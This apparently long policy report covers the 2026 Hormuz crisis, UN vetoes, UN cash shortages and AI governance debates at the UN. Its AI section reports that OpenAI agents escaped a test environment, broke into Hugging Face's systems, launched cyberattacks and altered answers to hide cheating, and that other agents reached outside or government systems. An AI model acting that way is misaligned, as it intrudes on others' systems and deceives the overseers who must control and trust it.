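At the start of December the Strait of Hormuz was partly closed. Iran requires ships to have a permit and said on 10 November that it would not reopen the strait until the United States met its conditions. The American military still blockades Iranian ports and escorts other ships along a southern route close to Oman. The military claims to have protected more than 4,000 crossings in recent months, carrying two billion barrels of crude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*.

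Traffic counts differ widely because many ships switch off their transponders, which broadcast their position. Tan (2026) noted this in September in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*.

| Count | Ships a day |
| --- | --- |
| Average in 2025 | about 138 |
| American-assisted crossings, 22–25 November | about 32 |
| Tankers carrying oil, fuel or liquefied gas, 1–19 November | more than 26 |
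| Commercial ships with transponders on, last week of November | 5.4 |

The first two figures come from Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), and the tanker figure comes from UA.News' *More than 26 tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz daily*. The last figure, from IBTimes Australia, is about 6 per cent of that tracker's pre-war average, the same percentage given in EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). A headline based only on transponder-visible ships therefore makes the strait look much emptier than it is. Traffic was probably around a quarter of normal, though no complete count exists.

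Crossing the Strait of Hormuz is also dangerous. Seventeen tankers were hit in November, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval information service for merchant shipping. Minval Politika's *Ормузский пролив теряет танкеры на фоне атак Ирана*, citing the Financial Times, reports that at least three ships have sunk since the war began. Some exporters have switched to smaller tankers because Iran has been targeting the largest ones.

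### Who gains and who loses

The table shows roughly what a $10 rise in the oil price means over a year if each country keeps trading the same amounts as before the war. The trade figures are rounded.

| Country | Oil trade before the war, in barrels a day | Effect of each extra $10 a barrel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Exports of about 7 million | Gains $26 billion |
| China | Imports of about 11 million | Loses $40 billion |
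| United States | Net exports of about 2.5 million | Gains $9 billion |
| Iraq | Exports of about 3.4 million | Would gain $12 billion if it could ship normally |
| Pakistan | Imports of about 0.4 million | Loses $1.5 billion |

Russia is the clearest winner because its oil does not pass through the strait. The United States also temporarily eased some sanctions on Russian oil to keep the market supplied. *Russia's oil windfall outlasts the US's wartime waiver* (Gnana and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Russia's gains continued after that measure ended. How much Russia gains depends partly on the discount it must offer under sanctions.

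When oil prices rise, the United States as a whole gains slightly on trade, but drivers and other consumers lose. Americans use about 20 million barrels a day, so each $10 rise in the price of a barrel costs consumers about $73 billion a year, most of which goes to American producers. The government also has to pay for the war.

Iraq shows why most Gulf exporters lose. Almost all its oil left through the strait, and oil provides about nine-tenths of government revenue. If it can ship only half as much, the price has to double for it to break even. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can send part of their oil through pipelines that avoid the strait. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no such route, and all these countries have also suffered Iranian attacks. Iran can charge tolls, but the American blockade limits its own exports.

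China's loss of $40 billion is the largest in dollars, but it is only about 1 per cent of the country's foreign-currency reserves, whereas Pakistan's loss of $1.5 billion is about a tenth of its reserves. China was also the main buyer of the Iranian oil that the American blockade is meant to stop, and Pakistan bought nearly all its liquefied gas from Qatar. Other poor countries depend on fertiliser from the Gulf, so the blockade may also reduce their harvests.

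### Did oil revenue change the vote?

In the vote of 7 April, countries did not consistently follow their financial interest in the oil price. China lost from expensive oil, which gave it a financial reason to support the draft, but vetoed it. Pakistan lost more than most and abstained while its government was trying to mediate. The United States gained on trade but voted in favour. Russia's veto fits the volatility explanation, but China gave much the same reasons for its own veto despite having the opposite financial interest. A shared wish to deny the United States a diplomatic victory, or to protect Iran, explains both vetoes better.

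Russia's voting record is less conclusive. Russia was already benefiting from higher oil prices on 11 March, when it abstained on a resolution demanding that Iran stop interfering with shipping. The abstention suggests that it wasn't determined to keep the strait closed, but it may have abstained because it expected Iran to ignore the resolution. It may then have vetoed the later draft because naval escorts might bring prices down.

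Russia's financial incentive to veto the final draft may have been weak. Suppose that reopening the strait would have lowered the oil price by $20, costing Russia about $140 million a day. If the draft raised the chance of reopening by one percentage point, the veto saved Russia an expected $1.4 million a day. That is a small sum for a government fighting a large war, and Russia's relationship with Iran was probably worth more to it. The incentive would have been stronger if the draft had been likely to reopen the strait.

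Several kinds of evidence could show that a gain changed a vote:

- internal instructions or later testimony in which officials gave oil revenue as a reason
- an offer to drop the veto in return for money or sanctions relief
- a change of vote on the same text after the state's gain disappeared
- different votes by states with similar alliances and legal views but opposite financial interests

Russia's demands in the grain talks are evidence of the second kind, although Russia was withdrawing its consent to a deal rather than casting a vote. No comparable offer over the Hormuz draft is publicly known.

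Oil prices can help show how much was at stake. The price movements of 7 April cannot establish whether traders expected the draft to reopen the strait, because Russia and China vetoed it on the day of Trump's deadline, and either event could have moved the price. Traders reacted more clearly when Trump claimed on 2 August that a deal to reopen the strait was close. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by more than 5 per cent the next day, to about $83, even though Iran denied negotiating with Washington (Al-Monitor, *Oil falls 5% after Trump calls off Iran strikes*, 2026). A fall of that size costs Russia about $32 million for each day it lasts.

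Without the veto, Bahrain's final draft would have passed. The resolution might have persuaded some European and Asian governments to send escorts sooner, since several had been reluctant to join an American operation. But Iran had already ignored the demands of resolution 2817 and was still attacking tankers in November despite American escorts. Iran says it will restore normal traffic in return for a permanent end to the war and to the American blockade. The Council could not impose those terms on the United States, which would veto them.

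## The Emergency Platform and the UN's shortage of cash

On 27 March 2026, four weeks after the bombing of Iran began, Secretary-General Guterres set up a task force to get fertiliser and its raw materials through the Strait of Hormuz. The head of the UN's project-services office led it, and its members came from the UN's trade and shipping bodies and the International Chamber of Commerce (Massoud, 2026, *UN chief launches task force to safeguard Hormuz humanitarian flows*). Guterres had to put the group together for this one crisis. In 2021 he had proposed a procedure that would have been ready in advance, but member states never agreed to it.

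### How the proposal shrank

In September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the General Assembly promised to prepare better for crises of every kind. Guterres responded a year later with *Our Common Agenda*, a reform plan that included an "Emergency Platform". This was to be a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts in any sufficiently large crisis. It would have no permanent staff or headquarters. He set out the details in a March 2023 policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*.

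The brief defines a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a large part of the world's population and has knock-on effects in several sectors. COVID-19 and the 2022 jump in living costs both count. The brief lists seven kinds of future shock, including pandemics, cyberattacks and major events in outer space. The list doesn't mention nuclear war or AI, but it ends with a category for unforeseen risks.

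World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at a summit in September 2024. The UN separately publishes the pact's passage on its own response to shocks as *Action 54(a)*.

| | *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Policy brief, 2023 | Action 54(a) of the Pact, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What would start a response | The crisis itself: the platform would be "triggered automatically" | A decision by the Secretary-General after consultations | No trigger |
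| How long it would last | No fixed length, but not permanent | A set period, which the Secretary-General could extend | No period |
| Authority | To bring leaders and organisations together | A standing authority from the Assembly. UN agencies and development banks should report to the Secretary-General on their part in the response | To "consider approaches", within "existing authorities" and in consultation with member states |

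In 2021, "automatically" meant that a crisis of a certain size would start the platform. In the 2023 brief, it meant only that the Secretary-General would not have to ask the General Assembly each time. The brief set no size. It listed four things to consider (how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing arrangements could cope) and left the judgement to him. A fixed trigger would have been as hard to agree on in advance as the one in the "tail risk treaties" that Rhodes and Kemp suggested.

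By 2024 the standing authority had been dropped too. The Pact kept the term "complex global shocks" and the aim of a stronger response, but Action 54(a) does not mention a platform. Much of it protects existing UN organs and agencies by requiring that whatever Guterres developed support and complement their work without duplicating it. The Pact also specifies that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock. Africanews (2024) described the Pact as including measures "to mount an immediate and coordinated response to complex shocks", which suggests that leaders agreed to much more than they did.

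### Who objected, and what Guterres replied

According to the brief, member states welcomed the idea in early 2022 but wanted to know who would activate the platform, who would take part and who would pay. Some delegations, unnamed in the brief, warned against duplicating existing UN work. When Guterres presented the brief, the developing countries in the Group of 77 noted it "with interest" and put off commenting. Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen, of the Stimson Center in Washington, thought the platform seemed necessary, but asked how it would fit with the existing humanitarian system and what would count as "global" or as a "shock".

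The best-documented objections came just before the summit, on 19 September 2024, when Pakistan wrote on behalf of the Like-Minded Group, whose sixteen members also include China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Russia. Lynch's *UNGA 79 special edition* (2024) reports that the letter objected to five provisions, including the one on shocks, but does not give the group's reasons. Global Policy UN Watch's *Special Edition* (2024) lists three disputed paragraphs, on responsibility for development, government debt and climate finance, and none on shocks. Even if Lynch is right, the letter cannot explain why the standing authority disappeared, because the draft Pakistan objected to would, by his description, only have "considered" ways to strengthen the UN's role.

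Russia made the argument about sovereignty in public when the summit opened, proposing an amendment that said the UN and its agencies "shall not intervene" in matters that are essentially domestic. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria supported it. The amendment closely followed the wording of the UN Charter and covered everything the UN does, not just its response to shocks. Russia also complained that the diplomats who coordinated the talks had taken their text mainly from Western countries. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, replied that the amendment would not help them meet their hopes for the summit, and asked the Assembly not to act on it. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions (IISD, 2024), and then adopted the Pact by consensus.

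Guterres had already tried to answer all these worries in the brief. On sovereignty, he wrote that each state would keep the main responsibility for people on its own territory. On duplication, he would leave practical work to the existing agencies and use the platform for high-level meetings and public appeals. As for his own power, he would consult the president of the Assembly and the affected countries first, report regularly to the Assembly and close the platform when the crisis was over.

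The answer to the sovereignty objection is convincing, because the platform could not have ordered a government to do anything. The worry about the Secretary-General's power is stronger. He alone would have decided that a shock had happened, chosen which companies and charities took part, and extended the platform for as long as he thought necessary. Agencies would also have reported to him while remaining accountable to their own governing bodies, which might have wanted something different. Giving the General Assembly the sole power to extend the platform would have removed much of this objection.

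### What the platform might have changed

The Secretary-General doesn't need a standing authority to convene people. In April 2022 Guterres set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, and the Assembly welcomed it the following month. The Emergency Platform would mainly have saved time, because the UN would have kept a list of experts whom agencies had already agreed to lend, and a team could have started work at once.

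For the Strait of Hormuz, this might have saved up to four weeks, but the main problem was getting the parties to the conflict to agree. The task force designed a system for registering and checking ships that carry fertiliser, with arrangements in Oman to keep them from being attacked. Iran had said in March that it would ease humanitarian shipments, but five months later Guterres was still asking the parties to accept the plan. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation on maritime shipping mechanism* (2026) quotes him as saying on 24 August, "We have everything ready to do it," but every country involved in the conflict had to agree.

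The platform would probably help more after a volcanic eruption or a severe solar storm, when no government gains by holding up the response. In such a crisis, states and agencies mostly need to find out quickly what the others are doing.

A majority vote could have created the platform more easily than a working climate treaty. The Secretary-General's own staff would have run it, so the objectors would not have had to ratify anything. But it is unclear whether a majority wanted the stronger version. The Group of 77, which has more than two-thirds of the Assembly's votes, had promised only to consider commenting.

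The UN's tracking page for Action 54(a) marks two steps as complete: officials set up an internal task team by the end of April 2025 and wrote a short paper on definitions and existing mechanisms by the end of June. Consultations with governments were due in the last quarter of 2025, but no outcome appears to have been published. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future and the UN80 Initiative*, Guterres gave the Assembly a long list of progress on the Pact in April 2026, including AI, debt and tax cooperation, but did not mention shocks. Leaders will review all 56 commitments in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* when the Assembly's 83rd session opens in 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide what to do with the request.

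### Why one late payment can stop the work

Under the brief, the platform would have begun on "existing resources" and borrowed staff. Both have become scarcer since 2023.

Members' assessed contributions to the UN's regular budget depend mainly on national income. The United States' share is 22 per cent and China's is 20 per cent, or about $759 million and $690 million of the $3.45 billion budget for 2026. Peacekeeping has a separate budget, and voluntary donations pay for most humanitarian aid.

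Payments are due around January, but many countries pay in instalments or late in the year. The UN cannot borrow from banks, so it can spend only what it has received. A simplified calculation for 2026 shows the effect:

1. To carry out the whole budget, the UN has to spend about $288 million a month.
2. If every member except the United States and China pays in January, it has $2 billion, enough for seven months.
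3. If China pays before the end of July, the money lasts until about the second week of October.
4. If the United States never pays, there is nothing for the rest of the year.

In practice, the UN starts saving much earlier. It pays salaries first, and they make up about 70 per cent of the regular budget, which leaves about $1 billion for everything else. A missing American payment would remove nearly three-quarters of that, so managers freeze hiring and postpone work while they wait for the money. If a payment is only late, the work usually resumes once it arrives. *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* (Massoud, 2026) cites a UN official who said that China always pays in full, though often late in the year, and that outright non-payment is far more dangerous.

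These cuts do not require a vote. The United States has one vote of 193 in the Assembly and could not have passed a 22 per cent budget cut on its own, but it can have much the same effect by not paying. The Assembly's budget decisions are already binding, so changing the voting rule would not solve the problem.

Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes at least two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. Venezuela, which owes about $38 million, has lost its vote. The penalty would matter less to the United States, which would keep its seat and its veto in the Security Council.

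Free riding is a poor explanation of which countries pay. A small country could stop paying without noticeably harming the UN, so it should be more tempted to stop than the United States. Yet more than 150 members paid in full in 2025, according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse*. They may have done so partly to avoid losing their vote.

### Returning money that never arrived

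Until June 2026, an accounting rule as old as the UN made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference against its members' later bills, even if members had never paid that money.

Suppose the budget is 100 and members pay 77, which is about the share they paid in 2025. The UN cuts its spending to 75 to be safe. It has only 2 left, but under the rule it must count 25 as unspent and credit that amount against members' future bills. It can therefore bill them only 75 for the next budget of 100. If members again pay 77 per cent of what they owe, the UN collects 58. It then has to cut spending further, which creates an even larger credit.

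In a letter to all members in January 2026, Guterres called this a "Kafkaesque cycle" and warned that the regular budget could run out of cash by July (Prothom Alo's *Guterres warns UN could run out of cash by July*). On 30 June the Assembly agreed that the UN would return money only when it has it. The change is a four-year trial, although the headline of the article reporting it suggests it is permanent (Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). In the example, the UN would now return 2, bill its members for 98 and collect about 75. The new rule keeps the shortage from growing each year, but it does not make members pay what they owe.

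### Budgets, debts and jobs

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Regular budget for 2025 | about $3.7 billion |
| Regular budget for 2026 | $3.45 billion |
| Unpaid contributions to the regular budget at the end of 2025 | $1.56 billion |
| Unpaid contributions to all UN budgets, reported in May 2026 | more than $6.5 billion |
| American debt to all UN budgets, January 2026 | more than $4.6 billion |
| Regular-budget posts cut by October 2026 | 3,116 |

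The unpaid sum at the end of 2025 was a record and more than twice the previous year's. In January the United States owed about $2.2 billion to the regular budget, including its bill for 2026. Nearly all the rest of its debt was for peacekeeping. American debts were about 70 per cent of the total for all budgets reported in May. Massoud reports that the country accounts for roughly 95 per cent of the debt owed to the UN, which may be true of the regular budget alone.

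Guterres had started a savings programme called UN80 in March 2025, ahead of the organisation's eightieth anniversary. It has cut posts, merged payroll offices and moved some jobs to cheaper cities. He told the Assembly's budget committee in October 2026 that the effect on staff was smaller than people might imagine, because the UN had planned ahead, reassigned staff and paid others to leave early. For 2027 he proposed moving more jobs, mostly to Nairobi, and downgrading 14 senior positions. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) puts his proposed budget at $3.3 billion and the reduction at $40.8 million. The $3.3 billion was probably calculated on a different basis, since subtracting $40.8 million from $3.45 billion leaves about $3.41 billion.

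The worst predictions for 2026 did not come true. In January the UN official warned that, if the money ran out, the New York headquarters would have to close by August and September's meeting of world leaders would not take place. The Assembly was still meeting there in October. The spending cuts and the new rule on credits probably both helped. Over the summer a document sent to the US Congress showed that the United States intended to pay $725 million towards its debt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. But in October India called unpaid contributions "unacceptably high" and the state of peacekeeping finances "more worrisome" (The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026)). India sends many soldiers on UN missions, and when the UN is short of cash, it is often late in reimbursing countries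 that do so.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

In early January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, nearly half of them part of the UN. He said they "undermine America's independence and waste taxpayer dollars on ineffective or hostile agendas", according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. The list included the climate convention, the UN's population fund, its agency for women and its trade and development body, which later joined the Hormuz task force. The withdrawal from WHO was a separate decision, made the year before.

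The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the government would write no more "blank checks" and was cutting ideological waste and bureaucracy. Unlike WHO, some of the bodies on the list are UN offices funded by the regular budget. A member that stops attending their meetings still owes its full share of that budget.

Trump had also launched a Board of Peace that month. It began as a plan to supervise the rebuilding of Gaza, but when he invited some 60 leaders to join, he described it as a new approach to conflicts around the world. He made himself chairman, with a personal veto over its membership and nearly all its decisions. Twenty-five leaders, none from a major American ally, had joined by the end of January. Guterres replied that only the Security Council can require every state to comply with its decisions on peace and security.

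### Do members want a weak UN, or has it earned their distrust?

The history of the Emergency Platform supports the view that member states keep the UN weak on purpose. They welcomed the Secretary-General's crisis group in 2022, so they can hardly have doubted that he could run one, but they would not let him decide when to set up the next. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the UN's finances, in which governments keep giving it new tasks while increasingly attaching conditions to their money.

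Not all members are to blame for the cash crisis, however. Most paid in full, and in June the General Assembly changed a rule that had been making the UN poorer. Even in their response to the Emergency Platform, governments may have cared more about keeping control of the Secretary-General than about making him fail.

The other view is that the UN's record gives members good reason to withhold money and powers. Some of the evidence comes from the UN's own supporters. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, complained in April 2026 that UNICEF and UNESCO once had separate roles in education but now both build schools and work on the content of schoolbooks. New Zealand's ambassador criticised a habit of "setting and forgetting", in which governments celebrate a text and then neglect it. Guterres admitted in the brief that the multilateral system was ill-equipped for COVID-19. UN80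 has shown that the UN could save money by sharing offices and moving jobs, and the UN might not have looked so hard for savings if members had paid promptly.

Duplication between two agencies is a reason to reform or defund them, but when a large member doesn't pay, the cuts fall on whatever work the UN can postpone, whether or not that work is effective. A shortage also makes the UN perform worse, which then seems to justify giving it less. Guterres warned in January that the UN could not fully carry out its 2026 budget unless members paid much more of what they owed.

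Trump's list of 66 bodies is more selective, but he accuses them of both poor performance and hostile aims. A government that thinks an organisation's goal is wrong will not want it to become more effective. Reform might persuade the United States to pay for parts of the UN whose purpose it accepts, but Trump would probably like a better-run climate secretariat even less. The UN has already cut more than 3,000 posts, yet the $725 million that the United States planned to pay would cover slightly less than one year of its share of the regular budget.

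## Advanced AI at the United Nations, 2023–2026

In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to artificial intelligence. Less than two years later, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel on the subject. Trump's government wanted few limits on an industry in which the United States was ahead.

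The catastrophic risks come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Terrorists might use such a system to design a biological weapon, or people might lose control of a system that acts against its instructions. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all frontier AI. Any UN limit would therefore have to work in the United States and China, which can each veto a Security Council resolution.

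### Resolutions that nobody opposed

Britain called the Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. Guterres supported a new UN body to govern the technology, and China wanted the UN to coordinate work on common principles. The Russian delegate doubted that the Council was the right place and thought specialists should discuss the subject first, possibly for years. The meeting ended without a decision.

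The Assembly had an easier task because its resolutions bind almost nobody. On 21 March 2024 it adopted the American resolution without a vote, and more than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but described AI governance as "an evolving area" that needed more discussion, the Jersey Evening Post reported. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on giving developing countries better access to AI, which 140 states supported, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The United States and China supported each other's resolutions, neither of which committed them to anything burdensome.

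In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. It covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. In it, the leaders also promised a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, but governments took another eleven months to agree on how the two would work. The General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325 (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

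A month later the Council held a second large debate, chaired by South Korea's president, but it produced no resolution. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country. The American delegate rejected any central control by international bodies. Greece's prime minister wanted the Council to "rise to the occasion", as he thought it had with nuclear weapons, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" (WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* quotes both). China's vice foreign minister said a consensus on global governance was urgently needed, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

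### What the panel and the dialogue may not do

The panel consists of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they publish a report that summarises existing research on what AI can do, its dangers and its effects. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The second is due in New York in 2027. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that the dialogue's chairs will then consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact.

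Resolution 79/325 gives both bodies narrow terms:

- Neither can set rules for governments or companies.
- Neither may deal with military AI.
- The panel's report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe any.
- The panel cannot inspect a laboratory or require a company to hand over information.

The panel's narrow terms probably help explain why the Trump administration let the resolution pass. The panel can still be useful within those terms. The UN's climate panel cannot tell governments what to do either, but its first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that led to the climate convention.

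### The vote on the panel

Guterres chose the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approves many such lists without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 members did not vote.

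The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and criticised Guterres's selection of the experts as opaque. She added that the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026). American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped run a large state-owned bank.

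A panel that can only summarise research does not seem to exceed the UN's powers. The complaint about how the experts were selected is stronger, because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. A government that distrusted one expert could only accept or reject all 40. Britain, which voted in favour, urged the panel to publish rules on how it would use evidence and handle disagreements among its members.

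The United States could have prevented the appointments if the Assembly had needed consensus rather than a majority vote. The panel could begin without American consent, but American companies hold much of the information it needs.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel was due to present its first report there, less than five months after the Assembly had appointed its members. Within days of the dialogue, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. A yearly report cannot keep up with events like this. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that in September a UN scientific panel found that the incident offered no guarantee that people could reliably control such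 systems.

### What the experts and companies asked the Council for

France held the Council's presidency in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), it was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Four outside speakers addressed the members. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

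| Speaker | Main requests |
| --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel | Licences for frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents with a shared way to report them, and agreements that promote systems that are safe by design |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and others about new threats |
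| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country could support, ways for states to verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of the full records of what AI agents did, and more use of open-source AI |

Bengio told the Council that the agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its own models reached other organisations' systems during tests. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Australia's prime minister said on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and read non-public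 files.

Bengio and the companies disagreed about who could stop the race to build stronger systems. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that managing the risks was ultimately too big a task for any one company. Bengio answered this kind of argument by saying that the race was "not a law of nature" and that companies could slow down if they wanted to. Companies do decide for themselves what to build, but one that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, which is another example of the free-riding problem.

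Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect AI companies' warnings are a form of advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic could also gain from standards that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, and Delangue's company depends on open-source AI. These interests are a good reason to examine each proposal closely, but they don't cast much doubt on the incidents, which outside experts had examined.

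Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 already prohibit much of this, because they apply whatever tools a weapon-maker uses. But no binding UN rule requires a company to test whether its AI system would help someone make such a weapon. States could easily agree to a ban that repeated existing law, but it would add little. Requiring companies to run these tests would meet American opposition to global regulation.

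### How the governments answered

Trump had told the Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Council that it should share good practices and leave regulation to each country. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. That is a reasonable warning against premature rules, but it is also an argument for a scientific panel, and the United States had voted against one seven months earlier.

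China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian site CNews (2026).

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted an international framework to regulate AI and compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. That comparison is less encouraging than he may have meant, because the Baruch Plan failed and governments took more than twenty years to agree on a treaty to limit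 the spread of nuclear weapons.

China spoke in favour of global AI governance without committing to limits on its own companies. Before the Assembly met, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither China nor the United States joined them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

### How to stop action without a veto

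The September meeting was a briefing, so the members had nothing to vote on. No draft resolution on AI is publicly known to have come before the Council, though drafts may have circulated in private, and no veto on record concerns AI. Sponsors would expect the United States to veto any binding text, and France and Britain would be provoking a veto from their most important ally.

States have also limited or delayed action on AI in bodies where nobody has a veto:

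- They can agree to create a body but narrow its terms, as they did with the panel.
- Where a conference works by consensus, they can hold out for weaker wording.
- They can use up the time with objections to the agenda or the rules of procedure.
- They can ignore a majority's recommendation, because the Assembly cannot enforce it.
- They can refuse to share information or to regulate companies on their own territory.

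Even if the Charter had no veto, the Security Council would still depend on national governments to enforce its decisions. If it ordered every frontier AI company to get a licence before training a new system, the American government would have to impose this on OpenAI and Anthropic. If the government refused, the Council could punish it only with sanctions on the world's largest economy. The order might still influence some companies, since they sell to customers in countries that would obey it.

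The General Assembly could create a shared register of AI incidents by majority vote, and willing governments could start reporting to it without the United States. The register would miss many of the most important cases unless American companies took part voluntarily, which they might, judging by their leaders' speeches.

### The Russian text of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Its title referred to support for the panel and the dialogue, according to the Russian site 72news.ru (2026). The 13-paragraph text opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, called for wider access for developing countries and left out military uses (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*,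 2026).

Reports differ on the date of the vote and the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) dates the vote to 25 November, but Sputnik published the result while it was still the 24th in New York. Russian diplomats and news outlets report 42 abstentions. EconoTimes reports 47 and cites a UN press release, which would normally be the better source. But EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution approved in the same batch, so it may have repeated that number by mistake.

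The draft passed whether 42 or 47 states abstained, because abstentions do not count towards the majority. Either figure gives a plausible turnout, 178 states with 42 abstentions or 183 with 47, and 183 also took part in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. Only the United Nations' 2026 list of how each state voted in the committee can show which figure is right.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said most delegations did not believe the arguments of countries that wanted to delay decisions. But only 79 states, about 44 per cent of those taking part, voted in favour, and at least 99 voted against or abstained. The draft would have failed under the Assembly's two-thirds rule for important questions, because only 58 per cent of votes, excluding abstentions, were in favour.

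Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian site Nakanune (2026). Chumakov said Western states could not accept even a simple text about sharing technology. The opponents gave other reasons, which EconoTimes reports:

| Country or group | Vote | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
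| European Union | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on substance |
| United Kingdom | Against | The vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Mexico | In favour | But it wanted respect for the mandates of the panel and the dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secure funding for poor countries to take part in the second dialogue |

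The European objection is more convincing than Chumakov suggests. European states had voted for the panel in February, so they did not oppose the bodies that the draft promised to support. The separate process was probably the review of the Global Digital Compact. If the Assembly adopts the Russian wording first, Russia can later present it as agreed language. The draft may also have lost some support because of its sponsors, and a similar text from Brazil or Kenya might have won more.

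Russia has a practical interest in the wording on access. Western governments restrict its imports of advanced chips because of the war in Ukraine, and a UN text against monopolies gives Russia another argument against those restrictions. Other countries can still be sincere in demanding access. Cuba, for example, said developing countries needed a real part in making AI and writing its rules.

The full Assembly is due to vote on the text in December. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will not require any company or government to share anything. The majority can decide the language the UN uses about AI without the support of the countries that opposed the text, but it cannot get access to their technology by passing a resolution.

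### Military AI and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Assembly deals with military AI separately, through its First Committee. In autumn 2024 the committee approved a resolution that encouraged states to look at the risks and share what they learned. The vote was 165 to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed and 6 abstentions (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). A year later a text on the same subject passed by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, but the United States was now among the opponents.

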